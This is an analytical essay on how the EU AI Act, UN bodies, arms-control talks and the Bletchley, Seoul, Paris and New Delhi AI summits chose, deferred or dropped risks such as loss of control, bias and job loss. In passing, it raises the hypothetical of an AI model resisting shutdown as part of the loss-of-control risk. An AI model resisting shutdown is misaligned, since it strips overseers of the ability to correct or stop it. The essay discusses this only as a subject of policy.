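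The panel had a broader subject than Bengio and colleagues and listed a broader range of risks, even though the same scientist helped lead both efforts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subject, because the panel's members come from every UN region and may have had different interests. But the panel did cover some of what Bengio and colleagues had set aside, and it plans a separate brief on AI and the environment.

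### From uses to models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by the use their provider intended. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, imposed strict duties on a list of high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit scoring, and required little more than disclosure for chatbots. This approach has much to recommend it, because image-recognition software that is harmless in a photo album can do serious harm when police use it, and because the authorities that supervise banks and employers understand uses better than they understand models.

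Because the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use, it focused mostly on harm to the people affected by each use, such as discrimination or injury from unsafe products. This approach was poorly suited to misuse, because criminals use systems for purposes the provider didn't intend, although the Commission did ask providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse. It was even less suited to loss of control, because a model might resist shutdown whatever it was used for.

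The proposal also had no obvious place for models without a fixed use. Suppose a developer sells a language model, and another company turns it into software that ranks job applicants. The second company then has a high-risk system and all the duties that go with it. The developer has none of these duties because it intended no listed use, although it may be the only one that knows how it trained the model.

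Member states took up this gap in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed a solution that favoured developers. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would carry the duties. The French presidency changed direction in 2022, and the position the Council adopted that December extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Commission would work out the details later, and a developer could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith. The Council's list of risks hardly changed, because it covered general-purpose systems only through their uses.

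In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties on providers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The duties applied to the model itself, whatever its eventual use. Providers would have to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. In the final negotiations France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on such models and preferred codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 gave providers of nearly all general-purpose models documentation and copyright duties, and gave further duties to providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

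This last category let in risks that the 2021 proposal had no good place for. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, give loss of control and easier access to chemical or biological weapons as examples. (The labels can confuse: loss of control is a malfunction in the scientific report and a systemic risk in EU law.)

The release of ChatGPT may well explain Parliament's work, but it cannot explain much of the Council's. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a year after the Slovenian text and only six days before the Council adopted its position.

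Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the Act's definition of an AI system mainly establishes regulators' jurisdiction and gives them little idea of what to look for. They would base the definition on the decision model, the data and the interface, which persist as products change. They also warn that the focus on high-risk uses could leave problems such as biased data in consumer products poorly regulated. Their framework would stay useful longer than one based on a frontier, but someone would still have to decide which of its nine issues to address first.

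The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, a late addition to the law, have applied since August 2025. The duties on high-risk uses were part of the original design, but in 2026 the EU deferred them by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note. The developer of a new language model therefore has duties under the Act today, while most of the duties on a company that uses the model to rank applicants do not apply yet.

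### Taking out the military user

Drafters can also keep a technology in scope but exclude one of its users, such as the military. The UN General Assembly's first two general resolutions on AI, led by the United States in March 2024 and China in July 2024, covered only the non-military domain. The Assembly kept that limit for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The final text of the Paris AI Action Summit, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens with a note restricting it to "civil applications and use of AI only".

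These limits differ in how they treat police and intelligence services. Neither is usually part of the military, so the UN wording leaves their AI in scope. "Civil" is vaguer, and few people would call an intelligence agency's work civil. The AI Act's exemption is broader than the UN's. The Commission proposed exempting only systems with an exclusively military purpose, but the final law also exempts those with exclusively defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A system used by a private contractor working for an intelligence service can therefore be exempt.

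Such limits probably narrow the study of concentration of power the most, because the most alarming version of that risk involves a leader who controls an army through AI. The UN panel can count supercomputers but can't examine what an army might do with them. The British introduction to the Bletchley summit also narrowed the scope of misuse. It referred to combating misuse by "non-state actors", which leaves out governments that use AI against their own citizens or their neighbours.

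The line between civilian and military AI is also difficult to keep to. The Paris drafters mentioned humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, in a statement on civil uses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 by again calling for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue cannot deal with military AI. In October 2025 the European Commission included defence among eleven sectors in its strategy for faster AI adoption, which Bruun and colleagues call a departure from the EU's traditional separation of military and civilian AI. The EU's AI Act, however, still regulates only civilian AI.

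There is still a decent argument for excluding military AI, because a panel with a military remit might never have been created. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, but when it voted on autonomous weapons and on military AI in December 2025, the United States and Russia opposed both resolutions. However, the exclusion did not win American support. The United States rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council, stayed away from its launch in September 2025, and took part only at working level the following July.

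### Where military AI goes instead

Diplomats have divided the excluded uses again, into autonomous weapons and other military AI. An expert group in Geneva deals with lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human intervention. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Other military AI goes to the General Assembly. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office, describes a 2025 report by the Secretary-General that focuses on areas other than these weapons. For that report, 31 states sent views, compared with 73 for a similar one on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the rest of military AI.

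When the expert group reopened the argument over definitions, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", which is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to delete it, partly because keeping it could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested adding text to clarify that a weapon would not fall outside the definition merely because it could be used without killing anyone.

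States also disagreed about which tasks a weapon must perform by itself. India, Japan and Singapore favoured a definition requiring it to identify possible targets, select one and attack it. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others wanted to omit "identify" because they thought "select" already covered it. Each extra condition can only remove weapons from a definition. If a human operator identifies the possible targets, and software then chooses one and fires, the system meets the shorter definition but may not meet the longer one. Supporters of the longer version replied that the shorter one could include ordinary guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues conclude that this apparently technical dispute reflects states' interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave unrestricted.

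The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that states settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

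This was some progress, since the expert group's previous task was only to formulate the elements of an instrument. But the new instrument has no settled legal status or clear content, and every state keeps its veto. A year earlier, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate. As the voting model would predict under unanimity, the text goes about as far as its most reluctant parties would allow. States that want more could negotiate in the General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, or outside the UN, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions.

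Talks on other military AI are at an earlier stage. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting held under the UN. Participants discussed systems such as Maven, which US forces had used that year to help identify targets in Iran. They considered options from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but agreed on little except that more talks would be useful. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

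It is even less clear which international body would address police use of autonomous weapons. The Geneva group works mainly with humanitarian law, which applies in war, so many states welcomed two days of consultations in New York in May 2025 as a chance to discuss law enforcement. The scientific panel could study the subject, since police are not usually military, but its mandate does not mention weapons. The Security Council can discuss civilian and military AI together. Its members debated misuse and loss of human control in September 2025, but South Korea, which convened the debate, did not seek any decisions.

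### The UN's civilian process after July 2026

The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Almost any civilian risk could fit under these themes, so what governments prioritise within them may matter more than the scope. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. In them, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and computing power) first. Most other groups put safety first.

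The drafters of the Dialogue's mandate had already narrowed what the Dialogue could lead to. The third revision of the UN General Assembly text, from June 2025, provided for a separate resolution on AI governance. The July draft replaced this with negotiations on a declaration. Under the final version, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

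The panel has a similar restriction, since it can warn governments about a risk but can't tell them what to do about it. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs declined to recommend policies in the first report because they thought that would politicise the evidence. But the mandate already required a "non-prescriptive" report. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists this condition among the changes of June 2025.

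The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the Dialogue's current mandate provides for no later session. When the General Assembly reviews the Compact, it may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel.

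## How the 2023 Bletchley summit chose its two priority risks

British officials limited the Bletchley summit to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. This excluded many systems but few kinds of harm, because the best chatbots could invent news stories, do office workers' jobs and make their owners very powerful, as well as help an attacker. The officials therefore narrowed the list of risks a second time, and the public record shows roughly when.

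On 4 September 2023 the UK government announced five objectives for the summit and gave a single example of a risk, the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. Ministers repeated the example on 19 September in a statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Neither text mentions loss of control, which the scope note made one of the summit's two priorities six days after the statement.

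The published texts don't show who proposed this, but one clue is the list of advisers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new team for evaluating advanced models, in the statement to Parliament. Of the seven advisers, three were senior security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and one was a doctor. Two were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center, which focused on keeping AI systems to human intentions. The other adviser, Matt Clifford, was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit and joined to connect the taskforce with it.

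Security officials would naturally think of misuse, and alignment researchers would think of loss of control. Nobody on the board came from a trade union or a competition authority. Schattschneider's theory would predict this, although the seven board members advised the taskforce and may have had no part in writing the note.

### The cut and the reasons for it

The officials began with a broad definition of AI safety. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as first issued, defines it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms can be deliberate or accidental, can affect one person or the whole world, and can be physical, psychological or economic. The definition would cover, for example, the harm to a clerk who loses their job because of a faulty algorithm.

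A few lines later, the officials kept only the harms most likely to arise at the frontier of AI, and from these they picked misuse and loss of control. They sorted harms by source, not by severity or the number of people affected.

The officials argued that governments needed to talk soon because models were improving quickly and unpredictably. That is a good reason to discuss loss of control, but also a reason to worry about jobs. They also said that a limit of about 100 participants would keep the discussion focused, which explains why the list was short but not why it contained these two risks. The case for choosing these two therefore rests mainly on avoiding duplication of work done elsewhere. The officials wrote that existing international processes and national governments could best address misinformation, bias and discrimination, and "the potential for mass automation".

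Their glossary defines mass automation as a process that leads to software completing tasks faster, more efficiently and more cheaply than humans can. It doesn't mention job losses, so a reader who started with the glossary might not see why mass automation was listed as a risk.

The note does not mention concentration of power, although this risk would have fitted the definition of frontier AI. The officials almost certainly knew about the subject, because the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, had published a first review of the market for such models on 18 September, and ministers mentioned it to Parliament the next day. Perhaps the officials thought the regulator was already dealing with the risk. If so, they could have deferred it in half a sentence, as they did with bias.

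The scope stated on the page never changed. According to the UK government's log, later updates changed the date of an online question session and added a summary of events and a guest list. Other documents were less strict about limiting the scope to the two priority risks.

### How the cut loosened

The UK government published a programme on 16 October with four roundtables on risk instead of two. Misuse and loss of control each kept a session. A third covered sudden leaps in capability, and a fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. Two of the three risks that officials had deferred to other forums were back on the agenda three weeks later.

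*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a background paper by the UK government, came out next, on 25 October, with a warning that it was not government policy. It grouped risks as societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and had separate sections on false information, job disruption and bias.

"Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" also blurred the scope note's line between priority and deferred risks. It put accidental falsehoods under societal harms and deliberate disinformation under misuse, so by its scheme the scope note had deferred part of a priority risk. It suggested that bias could count as an alignment problem, because a model that discriminates is behaving in a way its developers did not intend, and loss of control begins with the same kind of failure. It also listed concentration of market power as a factor that could make other risks worse, and warned that it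 might erode democratic norms. But it was a background paper and did not oblige anyone to act on any of these risks, including the two priorities.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the conclusions of the sessions on 1 November. Participants in the misuse session thought that models like GPT-4 made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people and that later models would make them easier still. In the session on loss of control, led by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, participants found existing systems fairly easy to control. They also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. Participants in the session on society used the word "existential" for threats to democracy and human rights. The programme's description of that session had included "bias", and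 the later description did not, though participants still discussed fairness and societal bias.

None of the eight summaries mentions job losses. Concentration of power came up in the session on what scientists should do, where participants warned against repeating the experience of the internet.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), whose wording governments had to agree on, is closer to the scope note. Twenty-eight countries and the EU named two risks, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They dropped the scope note's reference to non-state actors, so their wording also covers misuse by governments. They added disinformation as a risk that frontier AI could amplify. They called bias, privacy and fairness important and urgent, but welcomed efforts on them in existing forums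 and limited their own agenda to frontier AI. The declaration mentions employment only in a list of areas where AI is already in use and poses risks, and it does not mention concentration of power.

On the second day, 2 November, ministers returned to disinformation. They discussed deepfakes in the many elections due the following year and called for rapid action by governments and industry, according to the UK government's roundtable summaries for that day (*AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023).

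The last text, the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), reports that the roughly 150 participants considered misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing, but disagreed about which risks should come first. The chair listed election interference as a subject for future sessions and recorded a discussion of market concentration and monopolies, without proposing any action on them. The summary covers training and access to "newly created jobs", but not the jobs that AI might eliminate.

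| Risk | Scope note | Background paper | Roundtables, 1 November | Declaration | Chair's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Named | Optional | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Optional | Named | Named | Named |
| Misinformation | Deferred | Optional | Named | Named | Deferred |
| Bias | Deferred | Optional | Named | Deferred | Deferred |
| Job loss | Deferred | Optional | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
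| Concentration of power | Omitted | Optional | Optional | Omitted | Optional |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, the Declaration's line on disinformation is much weaker than its lines on misuse. Still, the restriction to two priority risks loosened most in discussions and least where governments had to make commitments. Job loss is an exception, because officials had acknowledged it in September and then it almost vanished.

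### What happened to the deferred risks

The scope note named four international processes that were working on other harms: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. This list was not meant to be complete, and the 4 September announcement had also included the UN and the G20. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, names nine countries at Bletchley that were not represented in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. One of them, Ukraine, belongs to the Council of Europe. The other eight, which include China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, belonged to none of the four. The officials were telling these eight governments that bias and automation would be dealt with in forums where they were not members.

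Of the risks left to other forums, misinformation was the best covered. Forrester's *UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* (2023) dates the G7's guiding principles and code of conduct for AI developers to 30 October, two days before the summit. G7 members had also committed to projects on disinformation and election integrity. So another forum was working on the problem, and ministers at Bletchley took it up too. However, the projects were still only promises, and a code of conduct depends on companies choosing to follow it.

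The most ambitious effort on bias was a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe was negotiating at the time. The UK and others welcomed it at the summit. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the Council adopted the text in May 2024. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including three Council of Europe members.

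In October 2026, nearly three years after Bletchley, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* recorded 21 signatures and one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The UK signed in September 2024, on the day the convention opened for signature, but has not ratified it.

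Even once the treaty is in force, governments can choose how to deal with private companies, which do most of the hiring and lending. Norway has said it will apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine prefers "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, whose duties on high-risk uses it has postponed. Discrimination by hiring software therefore went from Bletchley to the Council of Europe and from there to the EU, where it is still waiting. (Ordinary equality law applied to employers all along.)

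Job loss fared worst. The chair's statement connects the G7 with disinformation and the Council of Europe with rights, but it connects no forum with unemployment. Participants praised the OECD and the Global Partnership for their research and evidence. Either body could study the labour market, but neither can make a government or a company act on job loss.

The scope note also relied on domestic policy, giving the UK's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation as its example. The government had proposed five principles for regulators and set up a central team to monitor AI risks, and the regulators for medicines and nuclear power had begun work of their own. But Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". The domestic process to which officials had referred these risks was also waiting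 for the summit. Ministers had told Parliament that they would respond to the white paper's consultation late in the year, so that they could take the summit's outcomes into account.

At Bletchley the UK promised that its new AI Safety Institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech because others were addressing them (UK government, 2025). The UK had given the same reason in 2023 for narrowing the summit's agenda, and the institute was supposed to cover what the summit left out. The Independent reported that Kyle insisted the institute's work would not change. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI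 Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

The duplication argument was therefore about half right. Other bodies were working on misinformation and bias in 2023, as the officials had written, but they had little power to act. The officials also deferred the risk from automation without naming any process that had taken responsibility for it.

### The dispute over the summit's focus

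Critics objected within hours of the scope note's publication. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the interests of creative workers as other possible priorities.

The largest protest came on 30 October, when more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives the letter's main passages. The signatories complained that the event was closed and preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted governments to deal with algorithms that deprive people of jobs or loans, with biometric surveillance and predictive policing, and with a few technology companies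 capturing "even more power and influence". They argued that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

The letter criticised both the summit's subjects and its guest list, and the evidence for the second complaint is mixed. The UK government's guest list has 46 academic and civil society organisations and about 40 companies and industry groups. It includes two of the letter's signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla (through the Mozilla Foundation). But it includes no trade unions, although union federations representing tens of millions of workers signed the letter. Their absence may help explain why nobody at the roundtables seems to have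 pressed the question of jobs.

Access was also much narrower on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta as participants in the leaders' session on testing new models.

It is harder to show that companies steered the choice of risks. They supplied the term "frontier", and the omission of market power suited them. But loss of control is an awkward risk for a developer to promote, because the remedies fall on developers. Companies at Bletchley agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and participants discussed requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have found misuse by criminals a more convenient subject.

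China's involvement better explains one part of the cut. Frank observes that American officials worried a lot about Chinese cyber-espionage, yet the summit's discussion of cyberattacks seemed limited to non-state attackers. The hosts had made an effort to bring China in, so they had little reason to start an argument about Chinese hacking.

In reply, the UK government pointed to 24 events before the summit, where participants raised deepfakes, jobs, bias and autonomous weapons, and promised that their views would inform later policy. Sunak addressed the choice of risks in a speech on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he said that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. This is a reasonable argument for spending some time on an unlikely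 disaster, but it does not show how much time, or why an already common harm should get less.

By the end, few people were defending an exclusive focus on either immediate effects or existential risk. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), four British academies called for systems to deal with both. Participants at the summit likewise noted that work on one need not exclude the other. Governments have many departments and can work on both, but that is harder in a two-day meeting.

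### What the narrow scope made possible

Supporters of the narrow scope can argue that without it, heads of government would not have discussed loss of control at all. Unions, human rights groups and lawyers were already raising bias and job loss, while loss of control had the backing of a small group of researchers and was known as science fiction. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* quotes Sunak's speech of 26 October, in which he warned of a risk that humanity could "lose control of AI completely", though only in the most unlikely cases. A week later China, the United States and 26 other countries agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional.

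The OECD had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, so Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) is wrong to call the result the first international declaration on AI. The agreement on catastrophic risk was still new enough to matter. Governments also commissioned the scientific assessment that Bengio still chairs, which has continued to bring loss of control to officials' attention.

In the Declaration, governments described the risk of losing control of AI as "issues of control", a phrase mild enough to cover a chatbot that ignores instructions. On the first day, participants raised the possibility of a pause in AI development, but the Declaration does not mention it. China signed the Declaration but was not among the governments listed at the session on testing.

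There is no direct way to test whether a longer list of risks would have pushed loss of control off the summit's agenda. French officials later wrote a broader list that left it out, which suggests that the risk is easily dropped when there are many others, but they were different officials with different interests. The British programme is a closer comparison, because the same hosts doubled the number of risk sessions in October and still included loss of control. The British officials probably did need to single it out in September to get it onto the agenda, but they could then have added a session on jobs, or on the power of the companies attending, without losing it.

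## How later summits were organised and their declarations edited

At Bletchley, loss of control had its own session, led by a minister, and a published summary. Later hosts organised their summits around themes such as work, culture or access to computing power. A risk that fits none of the themes has no organiser, no working group and no slot in the programme. A delegate who wants to discuss models that resist shutdown then has to persuade the group on work or culture to add the topic to its agenda.

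Governments narrow the list again when they edit the declaration. The host circulates a draft, each government marks the words it cannot accept, and the host looks for a version that everyone will sign. Cutting a phrase is usually easier than adding one, because a government that likes the phrase will probably sign without it, while one that objects may refuse to sign. As in the unanimity model, the text should end up close to the position of the least willing government. But a summit host can also decide to do without that government's signature.

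### A deadline set in Seoul

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. They added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals, but the list of risks changed little and still included the severe ones. Companies promised to write safety frameworks setting out how they would test their models and what they would do if the results were alarming.

Governments also promised to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without precautions, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. One threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If governments share a threshold, a developer whose model crosses it has to add safeguards or hold the model back, rather than deciding for itself what is too dangerous.

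The governments wanted to do this before the next summit, in France. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes their pledge, made "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". A government could keep that pledge by writing a proposal, even if nobody adopted it. The pledge also relied on the French organisers to leave room for the subject.

Outside groups tried to hold governments to what they had agreed. CFG, a European think tank, suggested that governments in Paris agree on the need for common thresholds, start with rough qualitative ones and improve them over time. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American group that campaigns on extreme risks, wanted the summit to build a shared understanding of global AI risks, "chiefly loss of control risk".

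### Five tracks in Paris

The French officials' note of November 2024, which the Council of the European Union circulated, divided the summit into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Each track had an envoy, who worked with an international group to prepare results for leaders to announce. The officials' list of risks included malicious use but not loss of control, which did not obviously fit any of the tracks.

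Thresholds could have gone under the trust theme, but the officials' examples of work closest to that theme were tools against cyberattacks and disinformation, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. They then singled out three areas, not including trust, that could produce the summit's main results: open and inclusive AI, sustainable AI, and global governance. Global governance could have covered thresholds, but the officials described its aim as making governance clearer, more inclusive and more efficient. A proposal on dangerous models would therefore have needed its own group's support and then had to displace one of the three areas the hosts already preferred.

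The same arrangement drew attention to other risks. Job loss, which had no session at Bletchley, was now the responsibility of one of the five envoys, and signatories of the Paris statement promised a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. Observatories do not prevent job losses, but they were more than the effects of frontier AI on work had received in 2023.

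The French organisers had a reasonable case for a broad summit. They argued in the note that governments had to both grasp AI's potential and ensure that people design and use it responsibly, which required partners from every sector and region. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people from 30 countries in the plans for Bletchley. Many of these countries had no frontier developers to regulate, but they had workers, schools and hospitals that would use AI products. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, said in remarks The News published.

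Bouverot was less persuasive in dismissing catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley reviewed the evidence in its first edition, published a week before the summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, complains that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room, while groups presenting work on security threats and company safety frameworks had to book hotels around Paris.

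RUSI found that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted", so they had not simply replaced future harms in the discussion. Claire Fernandez of the digital rights network EDRi complained that the summit ignored AI's harms to people and the environment. Much of the attention went to investment, including the €109 billion for French AI that Macron announced.

### From monitoring to noting

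The statement's drafts show some of this narrowing. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) compares an early draft with the final text. In the early draft, governments committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, but in the final text they only "note" those commitments. Monitoring would have required somebody to collect the companies' safety frameworks and report which companies had not written one, while noting the commitments requires no work.

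The drafters also dropped a reference to the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

A leaked draft dated 30 January 2025 already has the word "note" and lacks the network, so the drafters had made both changes by then. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission presented drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments.

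Hersey does not date the early draft or identify who wanted the change. The timing is consistent with American pressure, since President Trump took office on 20 January, between the first two of those meetings. But if the Americans did ask for these cuts, it is odd that the drafters kept the language on diversity and international institutions that the United States reportedly disliked. The French may have softened the text themselves to please companies whose investment they were seeking.

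After the summit, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the final statement "identical to the leaked draft". Apart from paragraph numbers and layout, the AI Action Summit text that EU officials circulated for adoption on 7 February has only two differences from the leak. Its six main priorities match the leak word for word, and the sentence about job observatories contains the same grammatical mistakes.

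First, the drafters rewrote a sentence about other forums. In the earlier version, governments had "take[n] notes of efforts and discussions" there, and in the later version they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This change has no visible effect on any risk. Second, and more importantly, the drafters added a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". In November the French had planned a discussion of military AI in Paris. The footnote kept the subject out of what governments endorsed, though it did not forbid that discussion.

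EU governments were still proposing edits at this stage. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in its register of EU documents, lists written comments from Austria dated 31 January. EU officials wrote that the version submitted on 4 February reflected delegations' feedback. The footnote may therefore have come from a member state, though governments outside the EU could also have asked for it.

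By that last week, little on safety was left to remove. The word "risk" occurs once in the statement, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The statement does not mention malicious use, which had been on the French list in November, or thresholds, which governments had promised to work on in time for this summit.

### Two refusals

According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the declaration, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, and they gave almost opposite reasons. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. TVC News carried a fuller version of the statement, which added that the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill,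 reporting for Reuters, also quote the spokesperson as saying that the UK would only sign what was in its national interest.

CSIS reports that the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had foreseen both refusals when Transformer showed him the leaked draft. He thought that signing would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that the UK should strongly consider not signing if the US didn't. The UK may therefore have refused because the US did, and looked for a respectable explanation.

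The result only partly fits the theory of consensus editing. If the hosts had needed every signature, they would have cut the words that the United States resisted, starting with "Inclusive and Sustainable" in the title. They kept those words, and the United States did not sign. France seems to have insisted on wording about inclusion and sustainability but not on wording about severe risks, so the safety wording, including the commitment to monitor company pledges, was dropped.

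Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Hosts of large summits might fairly reply that a non-binding paragraph on catastrophe would not have made any model safer. The monitoring might have, because it would have shown the public whether companies were keeping their word.

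### New Delhi's seven pillars

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in February 2026. The organisers of the Indian summit arranged its agenda around seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Trustworthy AI is the only pillar that could easily cover misuse or loss of control.

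Aguirre and Tegmark (2026), who lead the Future of Life Institute, had proposed a way to fit extreme risks into India's priorities. They called for developing countries to help evaluate the most dangerous AI capabilities through joint arrangements, and to take part in international work on biosecurity and loss of control.

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February. The Council issued a second copy under the same title on 13 February for endorsement at the summit. The declaration's wording is the same in both. The adopted text also appears to match, judging by the passages that the news agency AFP quoted in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). If earlier drafts ever had a paragraph on severe risks, governments cut it before 10 February.

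Word counts roughly show how far the text had moved, even from Paris. The table also includes the Paris Call, a narrower declaration that France organised in November 2026. The counts exclude titles and signatory lists.

| Word | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk or risks | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Misuse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
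| Control | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Voluntary | 1 | 10 | 0 |

These counts include passing remarks as well as commitments. Two of the four uses of "control" in the Paris Call are not about AI escaping control, and one of the Paris statement's four uses of "safety" is in the name of the Bletchley summit. But the zeros for New Delhi probably reflect a real omission, because the drafters did not use other words for the same dangers. The closest they came was a remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". AFP described the declaration as cautious about risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the text that the EU circulated names none of them.

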